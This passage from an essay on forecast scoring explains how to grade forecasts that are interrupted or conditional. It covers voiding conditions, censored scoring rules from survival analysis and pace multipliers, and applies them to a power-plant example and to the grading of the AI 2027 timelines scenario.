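| No stoppage, on time | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| No stoppage, late | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Stoppage, on time | 0.06 | void | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Stoppage, late | 0.24 | void | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The unconditional forecast gets 0.38 for a late opening whether the builders were slow or a court stopped them. The other two columns separate these cases. Adding the three scores would be a mistake because a court order that delayed the plant would count against the forecaster twice.

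Metaculus notes that two forecasters can agree on the probability of each of two events but disagree about how the events are related. A second forecaster might also give 0.7 for no stoppage and 0.62 for an on-time opening, but believe that a stoppage would make no difference. That forecaster's conditional forecast would be 0.62 instead of the first forecaster's 0.8, and only the conditional scores could show which of them understood the plant better.

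The essay *Right for the Wrong Reasons* gives the example of a fencer who predicts a win, scores 14 of the 15 touches needed, and then wins because the opponent throws his mask across the hall and is disqualified. It similarly recommends splitting the prediction in advance into "I will score more points than my opponent" and "I will win the bout", rather than crediting it afterwards for being right in spirit. One commenter objected that someone betting on the bout should count every way of winning. That is true, so the unconditional forecast has to be published too.

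The probability of the condition may be the hardest of the three to estimate. If the forecaster can only put the chance of no stoppage between 0.5 and 0.9, the unconditional forecast is between 0.50 and 0.74. Even this range is more useful to the factory owner than an unlabelled 0.8, which lies outside it.

### How conditions go wrong

Some conditions are too vague to judge. If a forecast is void in the event of "serious disruption", the forecaster and the critics will probably disagree about whether a disruption was serious. Metaculus compares the criteria for resolving a question to a legal contract, because forecasters who read them differently can get bad scores through no fault of their own. In *Question Writing*, Metaculus asks question writers to consider how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened. The site also rejects most questions that would take its staff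 more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Both tests would work for conditions too. A forecast of advanced AI that assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown" would fail the second test unless it defined "substantial".

A precise condition can still be a bad one. For example, if any government order to stop work voided a forecast, a correct forecast of "2026" for Revolution Wind would have gone unscored. Requiring the stoppage to last a minimum time would avoid some of these cases. The Manifold newsletter *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* gives the example of a market on war with Venezuela whose criteria would count an attack on any ship that had left the country. Traders could easily judge whether such an attack had happened, but it isn't what most people mean by war.

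Another problem is that a condition may hold mainly when the event was likely anyway. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight illustrates this with a bent coin that you think has a 40% chance of landing heads. Someone sells you a contract that pays $1 for heads. Before the toss, a laser scan measures the coin, and you get your money back unless it shows a better than even chance of heads. The contract is worth at least 50 cents to you, because the bet goes ahead only if heads is more likely than tails. If you thought the true chance was equally likely to be 20% or 60%, it would be worth 60 cents.

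The same thing can happen to a forecast that is void if investors abandon the plant. Suppose half of all projects are sound and would have a 90% chance of opening on time if funded, while the other half are troubled and would have a 30% chance. Investors stay with 90% of the sound projects and 30% of the troubled ones. Out of 100 projects, 45 sound ones and 15 troubled ones keep their investors, and on average 45 of those 60 open on time. The correct conditional forecast is therefore 75%. But if a government guaranteed funding for all 100, only 60 would open on time.

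The 75% is the forecaster's honest estimate, and a proper scoring rule would reward it. But it doesn't measure the chance that an abandoned plant would have opened on time with its funding intact, so the forecaster can't use it to claim that the plant probably would have. Conditions for outside delays work best when they name events that are about equally likely to hit sound and troubled projects. The US order that stopped five offshore wind projects at once in December 2025 looks closer to such an event than an investor's decision to abandon one of them.

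Dynomight criticized futarchy, Hanson's proposal that governments choose policies using conditional markets. Hanson agreed in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices can be badly biased, but only when somebody makes the decision using information that came out after traders set the price. He suggested letting people with inside information trade, and waiting until shortly before a decision to announce when it will be made. Making the decision at random also removes the bias.

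A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, tested the problem with a real market on two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders would learn which a day before the market closed. The coin with the higher price would then be tossed, and bets on the other refunded. Traders pushed B up to 90%, although A was slightly more likely to land heads. According to the newsletter, this setup was artificial because decision-makers rarely have such exact odds or know that the answer will come out just before they choose. But date forecasters often face the sequence Hanson warns about. They publish a forecast years ahead, news about the project comes out, and a court or an investor then decides whether to stop it.

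The incentives are worse if the forecast determines whether the condition holds. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that markets which choose an action by a fixed rule, such as always taking the option with the highest forecast, do not always reward honesty, whatever scoring rule they use. Suppose a ministry will build at whichever of two sites is forecast as more likely to open on time, and will void the forecast for the other. A forecaster believes the chances are 50% at the first site and 10% at the second. If they report this, the ministry builds at the first site and their expected Brier score is 0.25. If they claim 5% for the first site, the ministry builds at the second, where their honest forecast of 10% has a better expected score of 0.09.

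A forecaster can also add so many exceptions that the forecast almost never counts. Ten independent exceptions, each with a 10% chance of occurring, leave a 35% chance that the forecast will be scored. In betting markets, frequent voiding also discourages people from correcting bad prices. In an example from the Manifold newsletter, a trader thinks a price of 50% should be 80%, but the market won't pay out for years and has an even chance of being voided. A savings account paying 4% might be a better use of the money. Publishing the probability that the condition will be met makes excessive exceptions obvious, and the unconditional forecast is scored either way.

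Finally, some forecasters add the condition after they have missed the date. With the probabilities above, someone would stop work on 30 plants out of 100, and 24 of those would open late and 6 on time. A forecaster who named the condition in advance excludes all 30 from scoring, while one who waits can exclude the 24 misses and keep the 6 successes. GJ Open doesn't let people delete or withdraw forecasts, to keep them from escaping a bad score they see coming. Adding a condition later would have the same effect as deleting the forecast. The outside cause may still explain the delay, but whether to accept an excuse offered afterwards is a separate question.

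### When "other things being equal" empties a claim

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*) clauses. Take the forecast "The plant will open in year 3, other things being equal." If the clause covers anything that could delay the plant, the forecast is true whether or not the plant opens that year.

In 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos told a story about a physicist who keeps blaming outside interference for a failed prediction. The physicist uses Newton's laws to calculate a planet's path, and the planet strays from it. The physicist keeps Newton's laws, suggests that an unseen planet is pulling the first one off course, and asks for a bigger telescope to look for it. The telescope finds nothing, so the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. When the satellite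 finds nothing either, the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. Lakatos's point was that many theories rule out an event only if nothing else interferes, so their defenders can keep proposing new interference.

Lakatos thought such defences were sometimes legitimate. He counted a change made to protect a theory as progress if it led to new predictions and some of them came true. For example, astronomers discovered Neptune in 1846 after others had proposed an unseen planet to explain the irregular path of Uranus. If a change only explained away the last failure, he considered the theory to be degenerating.

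For forecasts, this suggests asking whether anyone can check the interference independently of the delay. A court order easily passes this test, because it has a date and someone who has never heard of the forecast can read it. "Conditions turned against the project" fails if the only evidence is that the plant is late. A clause leaves a claim without content when people can't tell whether the clause applied without knowing whether the forecast succeeded.

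The comparison is limited because a theory, unlike the forecast of a single opening date, goes on making predictions after scientists amend it. A forecaster who learns from one lawsuit can add a condition about courts to the next plant's forecast. That may improve the new forecast, but it doesn't change what they forecast for the first plant.

The usual argument against rejecting every forecast with such a clause is that all real predictions need one. Even Hempel's astronomers needed one, because they could not have listed everything that might disturb the planets. Metaculus similarly notes that its questions often assume, without saying so, that a data source will keep using the same methods.

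This reply works for the model behind a date forecast, because no model of a building project can include everything that might stop it. It is less convincing for the unconditional probability, which already allows for every kind of delay and so needs no clause. Even the conditional forecast of 0.8 needs only the one exception it names. If the condition mentioned only courts and government agencies and a flood delays the plant, the forecast is still scored, because the remaining 20% includes the chance of a flood.

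## Scoring only the period before the interruption

Voiding a forecast when somebody stops the work discards the evidence from before the interruption. The plant's builders had worked undisturbed for two years when the court order came, and A and B had both given probabilities for those years. The scorer can use that part of each forecast and ignore the rest.

The methods for doing this come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long something takes to happen, such as a death or a machine failure. A medical study may end while some of its patients are still alive. The researchers know that these patients outlived the study, but not by how long. Statisticians call such records censored. Leaving these patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is, because the people who live longest are the most likely to be missing.

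One difference between the plant and the patients is that everybody knows the plant opened in year 4. But nobody can observe when it would have opened without the court order. The record shows only that it would have been after the end of year 2. A scorer who treats the order as the end of observation is scoring forecasts of that unobserved date.

### Cutting off the forecast and the outcome

Taggart and colleagues explain how to score only the period before a cut-off when the cut-off is fixed and the same for every forecast. If the event has not happened by the cut-off, they replace its date with the cut-off. They also move all the forecast probability for later dates onto the cut-off. A proper scoring rule stays proper, because an honest forecaster asked to predict the adjusted date would give the adjusted forecast.

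The CRPS then simply stops counting at the cut-off τ. With F(s) as before, and O(s) equal to 1 once the event has happened and 0 until then, the threshold-weighted CRPS is:

∫ (F(s) − O(s))² ds, from 0 to τ

The censored log score is the ordinary log score if the event happened before the cut-off. If it did not, the score uses the total probability the forecaster gave to later dates:

−ln(1 − F(τ))

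By the end of year 2, A had given the plant a 30% chance of having opened and B had given it 5%. With the cut-off there, the censored log scores are:

A: −ln 0.70 = 0.36

B: −ln 0.95 = 0.05

The ranked probability scores for the first two years are:

A: 0.10² + 0.30² = 0.10

B: 0.02² + 0.05² = 0.003

A's log score for the whole table was 2.30, so the cut-off removes most of the penalty for the delay. It also removes all credit for predicting the plant's later start. A's 50% for year 3 and B's 85% for "year 5 or later, or never" now count the same way, since both lie beyond the cut-off. Someone who was certain that the plant would never open would get a perfect score of 0.

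B's lead is only weak evidence that B is the better forecaster. By A's own probabilities, A's expected ranked score for the first two years was 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.30, so A's actual score of 0.10 is better than expected. We would need many plants to tell the two forecasters apart this way. If courts stopped 100 similar plants at the end of year 2, about 30 would already have opened if A was right, and about 5 if B was right.

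The method still penalizes forecasts that gave a low probability to slow work before the interruption. If the order had come at the end of year 3 with the plant still unfinished, A's censored log score would have been 1.61 and B's 0.11.

Two simpler methods reward the wrong forecaster. Taggart and colleagues tested them on their 10,000 imaginary products, where Hannah should beat Penny, who expects failures too soon. One method is to wait four months and score only the products that have failed by then, about 21% of them. Penny wins because scoring only early failures rewards forecasters for predicting early failures. The other method is a published score called the survival CRPS. If a product fails before the cut-off, this score penalizes forecasters for expecting a failure after the cut-off, but if the product survives, the score ignores what they said about later dates. Forecasters can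 therefore improve their scores by claiming that every surviving product will fail right after the cut-off. Penny wins under this score too, by 0.005 to 0.007 with a cut-off at two months.

The table also includes Lucy, who has the least information, and two new forecasters. Muli knows more than Lucy but less than Hannah. Omar knows as much as Hannah but expects failures too late.

| Average score (lower is better) | Hannah | Penny | Omar | Muli | Lucy |
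|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, only failures within 4 months | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 | 0.841 | 1.749 |
| CRPS cut off at 6 months | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 | 0.440 | 0.627 |
| CRPS cut off at 12 months | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 | 0.920 | 1.339 |
| Log score cut off at 6 months | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.786 | 1.140 | 1.475 |
| Log score cut off at 12 months | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 | 1.827 | 2.243 |

Hannah comes first in all four rows that use a cut-off properly. The order of the others can depend on the date of the cut-off. Under the CRPS, Omar scores better than Muli at six months and worse at twelve, so the date of a court order could determine which of two imperfect forecasters looks better. Taggart and colleagues point out that a cut-off score measures accuracy only for people whose decisions depend on dates before the cut-off. For example, a score that stops at the end of year 2 is no use to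 the factory owner who needed to know about the end of year 3.

They also applied the method to real flood forecasts for eight places in Australia's Nepean–Hawkesbury river catchment. The forecasts cover the next 168 hours and estimate when the river will first pass a given flood level. In more than 81% of the 665 forecast runs, the river did not reach even the minor flood level in that time, so leaving out the cases without a flood would have discarded most of the evidence. The forecasting system that combined 12 simulations of the river did better than the one that combined 32. Its average cut-off CRPS was 3.29 hours against 3.74 for minor floods and 0.62 against 0.82 for moderate ones, and both differences were statistically significant.

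### Asking for a median instead of a mean

Many forecasters give a date instead of a full set of probabilities. Taggart and colleagues prove that, with a fixed cut-off, no scoring formula can reliably reward people for reporting their true mean date. A formula can do this for quantiles, such as the dates by which the forecaster is 10%, 50% or 90% sure the event will have happened.

Suppose two forecasters both give an event an 80% chance of happening at the end of year 1. The first puts the other 20% on year 5, for a mean of 1.8 years. The second puts it on year 3, for a mean of 1.4 years. If observation stops at the end of year 2, their forecasts for the observed period are identical. Both then expect the same score from any given answer under any scoring formula, so none can lead the first to answer 1.8 and the second to answer 1.4. Both medians are year 1, and the cut-off does not affect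 them.

The means differ because a mean depends on how late the late dates are, whereas a median depends only on when the probability that the event has happened passes 50%. If the median falls after the cut-off, the scorer can treat it as "later than the cut-off" and still score it fairly. The mean also becomes infinite if the forecast includes any probability that the event will never happen.

People who ask for dates should therefore ask for more than one quantile. A's median is year 3 and B's is in the last column, so a cut-off at the end of year 2 turns both answers into "after year 2" and both score 0. Their 10% dates differ, with A's at year 1 and B's at year 3. The usual penalty for naming a quantile too early is its percentage multiplied by the length of the miss, so A scores 0.10 × 1 year = 0.1 and B still scores 0. In the products experiment, Lucy's and Muli's 90% dates both fell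 after a six-month cut-off in about 97% of cases. A sample of 10,000 products was too small to show that Muli was better, but 500,000 were enough.

Taggart and colleagues give an example of such a forecast, for small boats and windsurfers in Sydney's Botany Bay. It gives the 25% and 75% dates for when the wind will first exceed 15 knots in an 18-hour period. If the wind may well stay below 15 knots throughout, the forecast can put the 75% date after the period. To forecast a mean arrival time, they would have had to guess how long after the period the wind would pick up. Using records from 2023 to correct the forecasts for 2024 reduced the average interval score from 6.02 hours to 2.66.

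### Interruptions at unpredictable times

A flood forecast ends after a fixed 168 hours, but a court order can interrupt a forecast at any time. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to random cut-offs. When an interruption comes first, the method cuts off the forecast at that date. When the event comes first, the scorer usually doesn't know when an interruption would have come, so the method averages the score over all the later dates when one could have come.

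Let G(s) be the probability that no interruption has happened by time s. If the event happens at time y, their version of the CRPS is:

∫ F(s)² ds up to y, plus ∫ [G(s) / G(y)] × (1 − F(s))² ds after it

The fraction G(s) / G(y) gives less weight to times that the scorer probably could not have observed. If an interruption comes first, y is the date of the interruption and the second part disappears. The censored log score is simpler because it doesn't need G. This is convenient when the interruptions are court orders, whose probability is hard to estimate.

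The scorer has to use the same G for every forecaster and estimate it separately from the forecasts. Jonkers and colleagues compared their scores with an earlier method that fills in what happened after the cut-off using the probabilities of the forecast it is judging. In four simulations, their scores always ranked the correct forecast first. Some versions of the earlier method ranked it second, and in one simulation three of them ranked it last of five, behind forecasts that put nearly all their probability on the latest possible dates. Their method can also misrank forecasts if G is badly estimated. When they deliberately used a poor model of the interruptions, one incorrect forecast got a Brier score of 0.1273, slightly better than the correct one's 0.1279.

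An older way to handle random cut-offs is to give extra weight to the cases that nobody interrupted. Graf and colleagues proposed this for the Brier score in 1999, and it is still commonly used. Suppose that A's probabilities are right for 100 plants, so that 30 open in the first two years. At the end of year 2, courts choose 14 of the other 70 at random and stop work on them. Of the remaining 56, 40 open in year 3. Each of the 56 had an 80% chance of avoiding a court order, so each counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 plants, and together they represent all 70. The weighted number that open by the end of year 3 is 30 + 40 × 1.25 = 80, which matches A's forecast of 80%. Leaving out the 14 stopped plants without reweighting would give 70 out of 86, or 81%, and counting them as failures would give 70%.

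Jonkers and colleagues show that this weighted Brier score is a special case of their method. The weighted score can fail when the scorer knows each case's cut-off in advance. Kvamme and Borgan found this in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019), using data on customers of the music streaming service KKBox. The data covered cancellations up to 29 January 2017, so the date a customer joined determined how long their record could run. For the longest subscription times, the weighted score favoured a method that Kvamme and Borgan had good reason to think predicted too many cancellations.

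This happened because customers who had cancelled were still counted after their cut-offs, while customers who had stayed were dropped, which rewarded forecasts of early cancellation. Kvamme and Borgan solve this by dropping every customer at the cut-off, including those who have already cancelled. Similarly, if a government order stopped all power plant construction on one date, forecasts for every plant should be scored only on deadlines before that date, even if the plant had already opened.

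### When work stops because the event is near

All of these methods for random interruptions assume independent censoring, which means that the date work stopped gives no information about when the event would otherwise have happened, except that it would have been later. The assumption can be conditional on what the scorer knows about each case, such as the type of plant. If the interruption gives further information about the event's date, the censoring is dependent, or informative.

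*Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (Lillelund, Qi and Greiner, 2025) gives the example of a cancer study that did not record how advanced each tumour was. Patients with advanced tumours relapse and drop out sooner. Standard methods assume the dropouts would have fared like the patients who stayed, so they make the disease look milder than it is.

The same thing happens to plants if their opponents go to court when an opening looks close. Suppose that plants open only in December and that, if left alone, 50 out of 100 would open in year 1 and the other 50 in year 2. In November of year 1, courts stop 40 of them for good. An honest forecaster gives each year 50%. A second forecaster expects later openings, and gives year 1 a probability of 1/6 and year 2 a probability of 5/6. The stopped plants cost neither forecaster anything, because neither had expected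 an opening before November. The censored log scores depend on which plants the courts stopped:

| Plants the courts stop | Open in year 1 | Open in year 2 | Honest forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 chosen at random | 30 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 40 that were about to open | 10 | 50 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The honest forecaster wins if the courts choose plants at random, as should happen under a proper scoring rule. But if the courts stop the plants that were about to open, the forecaster who predicted late openings wins, because those plants would have provided most of the evidence against that forecast. A pause in AI development could have the same effect if governments ordered it because a dangerous system seemed close.

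The bias runs the other way if investors mostly abandon troubled projects, because forecasters who name early dates then look better than they should.

You can't tell from the record alone which kind of interruption took place. The second row of the table has 40 stoppages, 10 openings in year 1 and 50 in year 2. The record would be exactly the same if one plant in six had been due to open in year 1 and the courts had stopped 40 at random, in which case the late forecaster would have been right. *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring* (Komiyama and Matsuda, 2026) traces this general result to a 1975 paper by Tsiatis.

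One response is to assume a particular link between interruptions and events. Lillelund and colleagues do this with a copula, a formula that describes how strongly two random dates are related. In tests on 12 datasets where they knew the true dates, their score was on average 12% to 16% closer to the correct value than the weighted Brier score. But the user must choose the form and strength of the link, and a single court order gives little basis for choosing either.

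Komiyama and Matsuda instead make no assumption about the link and calculate the best and worst scores consistent with the record. For the plant, these are the scores A and B could have received on "by the end of year 3?" without the court order. A would have scored better if the plant had opened in time, and B if it had not, and the two years of observation can't rule out either case. The range of possible scores would have been narrower for forecasts near 50%, because a forecast of exactly 50% scores 0.25 either way.

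With many cases, the ranges can be narrow enough to show which forecasts are better, but only if interruptions are fairly rare. Komiyama and Matsuda tried this on three real datasets, and the ranking from the usual weighting method held up only for data on early mortgage repayments, where few records were censored.

Whether the cut-off scores for A and B are fair therefore depends on why the opponents sued when they did. If they would have sued at the end of year 2 however far construction had got, the order is no evidence about A's forecast for year 3. If they sued because they could see that the plant was nearly finished, the order is evidence that A was right, but the cut-off scores leave out that evidence and put B ahead.

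### When the project ends instead of pausing

Some interruptions prevent the event altogether. A patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer have a cancer relapse, and a plant will never open if its owner cancels it. Statisticians call such causes competing risks, because whichever comes first rules out the other.

Suppose owners cancel 20 of 100 plants early in year 1, and half of the remaining 80 open by the end of that year. In year 2, the owners cancel 8 of the 40 that are left, and half of the remaining 32 open. After two years, 56 plants have opened, 28 have been cancelled and 16 are still under construction.

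A scorer who treats the cancellations as independent censoring would calculate the chance of opening within two years as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. This estimates the chance if no plants were cancelled, and it is correct only if the cancelled plants would have opened at the same rate as the others. Only 56% of the plants actually opened, and the factory owner needs this figure because it includes every risk.

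It can be hard to tell whether a forecaster meant to predict what happens before an interruption or when the event would have happened without one. Jonkers and colleagues forecast kidney injury in intensive care patients and treat both discharge and death as the end of observation. Their scores can test forecasts of what happens while patients remain in intensive care. To learn when the injury would have occurred without discharge or death, they have to assume that, among patients with the same recorded data, the timing of discharge and death is independent of the timing of the injury. They warn that unmeasured differences in how ill the patients are could make this assumption false.

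The alternative is to forecast both opening and cancellation. A forecaster could give separate probabilities for "opens in year 1", "cancelled in year 1", "opens in year 2" and so on, and the ordinary log or Brier score would apply to whichever happened. Jonkers and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Alberge and colleagues that provides a strictly proper score for cases where observation stops before either outcome. The power-plant table can't be scored this way, because its last column combines plants that open in year 5 with plants that never open. B put 85% there, and we can't tell how much of that was for slow building and how much was for cancellation.

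## Measuring the pace of progress instead of the date

Cut-off scores for the power plant leave out how much of it the builders had finished when the court stopped them. If the turbines were in place on schedule, that is evidence for A's forecast, even though no electricity had reached the grid. A pace multiplier includes this evidence by comparing the actual pace of the work with the forecast pace.

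### Calculating a pace multiplier

The forecaster publishes measurable steps on the way to the event, with a date for each. The scorer later checks how far things have got and calculates:

pace multiplier = time the forecast allowed for the progress so far / time it actually took

Suppose A's schedule has the builders finishing the turbines in month 24 and the plant producing its first electricity in month 36. If they finish the turbines in month 30, the pace multiplier is 24/30 = 0.8. At that pace, the plant will produce its first electricity in month 36/0.8 = 45.

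The scorer learns this six months before A's own date. The scorer can also tell from the steps whether the project is slow or has taken a different route. If the builders had given up on the design and bought a finished plant, their pace through A's steps would not measure their progress.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) applies this method to *AI 2027*, a scenario that described AI progress from 2025 through 2027 in enough detail to check along the way. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that the valuations of the leading AI companies would reach $500 billion in June, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, so the pace multiplier is 2/6, or about 0.33.

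If the forecast gives only a starting level and a later one, the scorer can divide the actual gain by the predicted gain. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, which gives a pace of 0.19. The result depends heavily on the starting score. In *tdko's Shortform*, the LessWrong user tdko wrote that the best score was about 64% when *AI 2027* was published. With that starting score, the gain was 10.5 points instead of 21, which gives a pace of 0.5.

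### Grading AI 2027

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, two of the scenario's authors, published the grading in February 2026, using data up to the end of 2025. They estimated that the quantitative metrics were progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Metric | Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Surprisingly slow |
| Length of coding task AI can do | Two versions of the forecast | Growth between the two | 0.66 or 1.04 |
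| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October | Well behind |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Growth from an early-2025 estimate | Late 2025 was close to that early-2025 estimate | Behind |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Growth, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

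The second row uses the 80% time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The row has two grades because the graph that the authors first shared contained an error and showed horizons growing too fast. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as on that graph and 1.04 times as fast as in a corrected run of their model. The 1.04 figure is the better test of the model, but 0.66 is more relevant to readers who had relied on the graph.

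The authors combined the metrics in several ways. The aggregates they displayed averaged across categories of prediction and ranged from 58% to 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. They were more interested in what AI could do with that computing power, which other metrics tracked directly, than in how much of it companies would have.

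Averaging over predictions can give a different result from averaging over categories. In a hypothetical example, if the seven computing predictions were exactly on pace and the other eight, in four categories of two, were at half pace, the average would be 0.73 over predictions and 0.60 over categories.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. For example, it predicted that AI agents able to order a meal or manage a budget would struggle to get widespread use, as ChatGPT agent did after OpenAI released it in July 2025. The scenario put the leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real lead was 0 to 2 months. They admitted that some of the successes, such as the description of how companies train models, were easy because they were already true at publication.

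### From a pace to a date

*AI 2027* depicted a takeoff over the course of 2027, in which AI went from fully automating coding to superintelligence. January 2027 was 21 months after publication, and the end of the year was 33 months after it. Dividing by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation with the other averages gives quite different dates:

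| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |

These dates assume a constant pace. The authors did not expect one, because they thought growth in computing power and the research workforce would slow. They set their own forecasting model to reproduce the 65% dates without these slowdowns, then added the slowdowns back, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The model left out the possibility that AI would speed up hardware research, which would have shortened the takeoff.

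The measured pace then rose to about 75%, according to a note the authors added in July 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was 70–90%, depending on the metrics and averaging method. They calculated that a pace of 75% would bring full coding automation in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% in early 2028.

In November, METR published a much higher estimate based on Anthropic's internal data. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help, a speedup *AI 2027* had forecast for five months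 later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

So on one measure, the scenario that had been too fast in February was too slow by November. Both grades could be right, since they use different measures and METR was looking at a single company. But they show how risky it is to rescale the rest of a scenario's timeline by one number. The blogger Zvi makes the same point about exponential growth in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he says small changes in acceleration can shift dates dramatically.

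The November estimate is also hard to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's many redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

### Late starts and stopped clocks

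A low pace multiplier can come from a bad starting estimate instead of slow progress. This happened with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software work. *AI 2027* overestimated the uplift that AI was already providing. METR later ran a randomised trial in which experienced developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The authors lowered their estimate for early 2025, and their estimate for the end of that year was then about the same as their original estimate for its start.

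Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecast had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 over a year, but a later study shows that it rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The pace is 0 if we measure from the forecast's starting point, because uplift ended the year at 1.2. If we use the corrected starting point, uplift rose by 0.2 instead of 0.3, so the pace is 0.67.

In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said that uplift had definitely progressed significantly during 2025, and that the grade was "arguably" too harsh. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* takes a middle position. The lower starting point did put the world behind schedule in one respect, but it also made pace a less natural measure for this metric.

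The distinction between a late start and a slow pace matters when someone turns the pace into a date. Suppose a project starts six months behind its forecast but then moves at the forecast speed. After 12 months it is where it should have been at month 6, so its pace multiplier is 0.5. If the forecast date was month 24, dividing by 0.5 gives month 48, but the project will actually finish in month 30.

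A stoppage produces the same error. When the court order against the power plant ends, 36 months have passed and the builders have done 24 months' work. Their pace multiplier is 24/36, or 0.67, which would put the opening in month 54. But they had been working at exactly the pace A expected, and they need at most 12 more months. To avoid the error, the scorer has to take the stopped time out of the clock:

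working pace = time the forecast allowed for the progress so far / (time elapsed − time stopped)

This gives 24/(36 − 12) = 1, and the remaining work puts the opening in month 48. Scorers need this correction to the pace multiplier to distinguish an outside delay from slow builders, and they can make it only if they know when and why work stopped.

The scorer needs to decide in advance which events count as stoppages. If any slow month counted as a partial stoppage, every forecast would end up with a working pace near 1. A court order is a good candidate because anyone can check it. But even without the order, the builders might have spent part of the year waiting for a replacement turbine, and excluding that part would hide a delay that belonged to the building process.

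Stoppages are also rarely complete. During a pause in training new AI models, companies might still be free to build data centres and plan experiments, so progress could be unusually fast when training resumed. Excluding the whole pause from the elapsed time would then make the measured pace too high, which could hide slow work at other times.

The AI Futures Project grades its forecasts by calendar time, but its forecasts are now conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues adopted this condition in August 2026, when they admitted that they had been unclear about whether their dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical slowdowns, and that some of them had assumed there would be none. To grade such a forecast after a deliberate pause, a scorer would need to exclude the pause from the elapsed time.

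### Why a pace multiplier is not a proper score

A multiplier describes how fast progress was relative to the forecast. To use it as a score, someone has to decide which values are good, and the obvious choice, closeness to 1, rewards exaggerated forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks a benchmark score will rise by either 5 or 15 points, with equal chances. If they forecast the average, 10, the multiplier will be 0.5 or 1.5, so its expected distance from 1 is 0.5. If they forecast 15, the multiplier will be 0.33 or 1, and the expected distance is only 0.33. Dividing by a larger forecast makes the miss look smaller, which is why this relative error favoured the optimist in Gneiting's simulation.

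The multiplier also doesn't account for the probabilities that forecasters assign. *AI 2027* described a single path, which Kokotajlo and colleagues had set in their most likely year, earlier than their medians. A pace of 65% therefore measures how far reality fell behind that path, but not whether they had given slower paths too little probability.

A pace below 1 doesn't show that a forecaster did worse than others, because the others may have expected progress to be too slow. In the grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo compare their predictions with a survey of forecasts for 2025. Its respondents also expected too much on SWE-bench Verified (88% by the end of the year, against an actual 81%), but they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months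 and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who took the leaders' six-month predictions to mean 6 to 18 months would have done pretty well. That range corresponds to a pace between 0.33 and 1.

The graders' choice of metrics can also change the result. In the August regrade, Lifland and colleagues removed the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions is reasonable when newer ones are available. But the SWE-bench result had been one of the worst, so the change of metrics may explain part of the rise from 65%.

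Their biggest miss in August was a survey measure of public attention to AI. The authors wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more salient to them than it had a year before. A commenter replied that he trusted the survey more than their impressions, because they mostly met people who were interested in AI. In the same discussion, someone relayed an objection that public awareness doesn't make AI progress faster or slower, so it belongs in a grade of the scenario but not in an estimate of its pace. The objection seems right, but it would have been more convincing before anyone knew that the metric would lower the grade.

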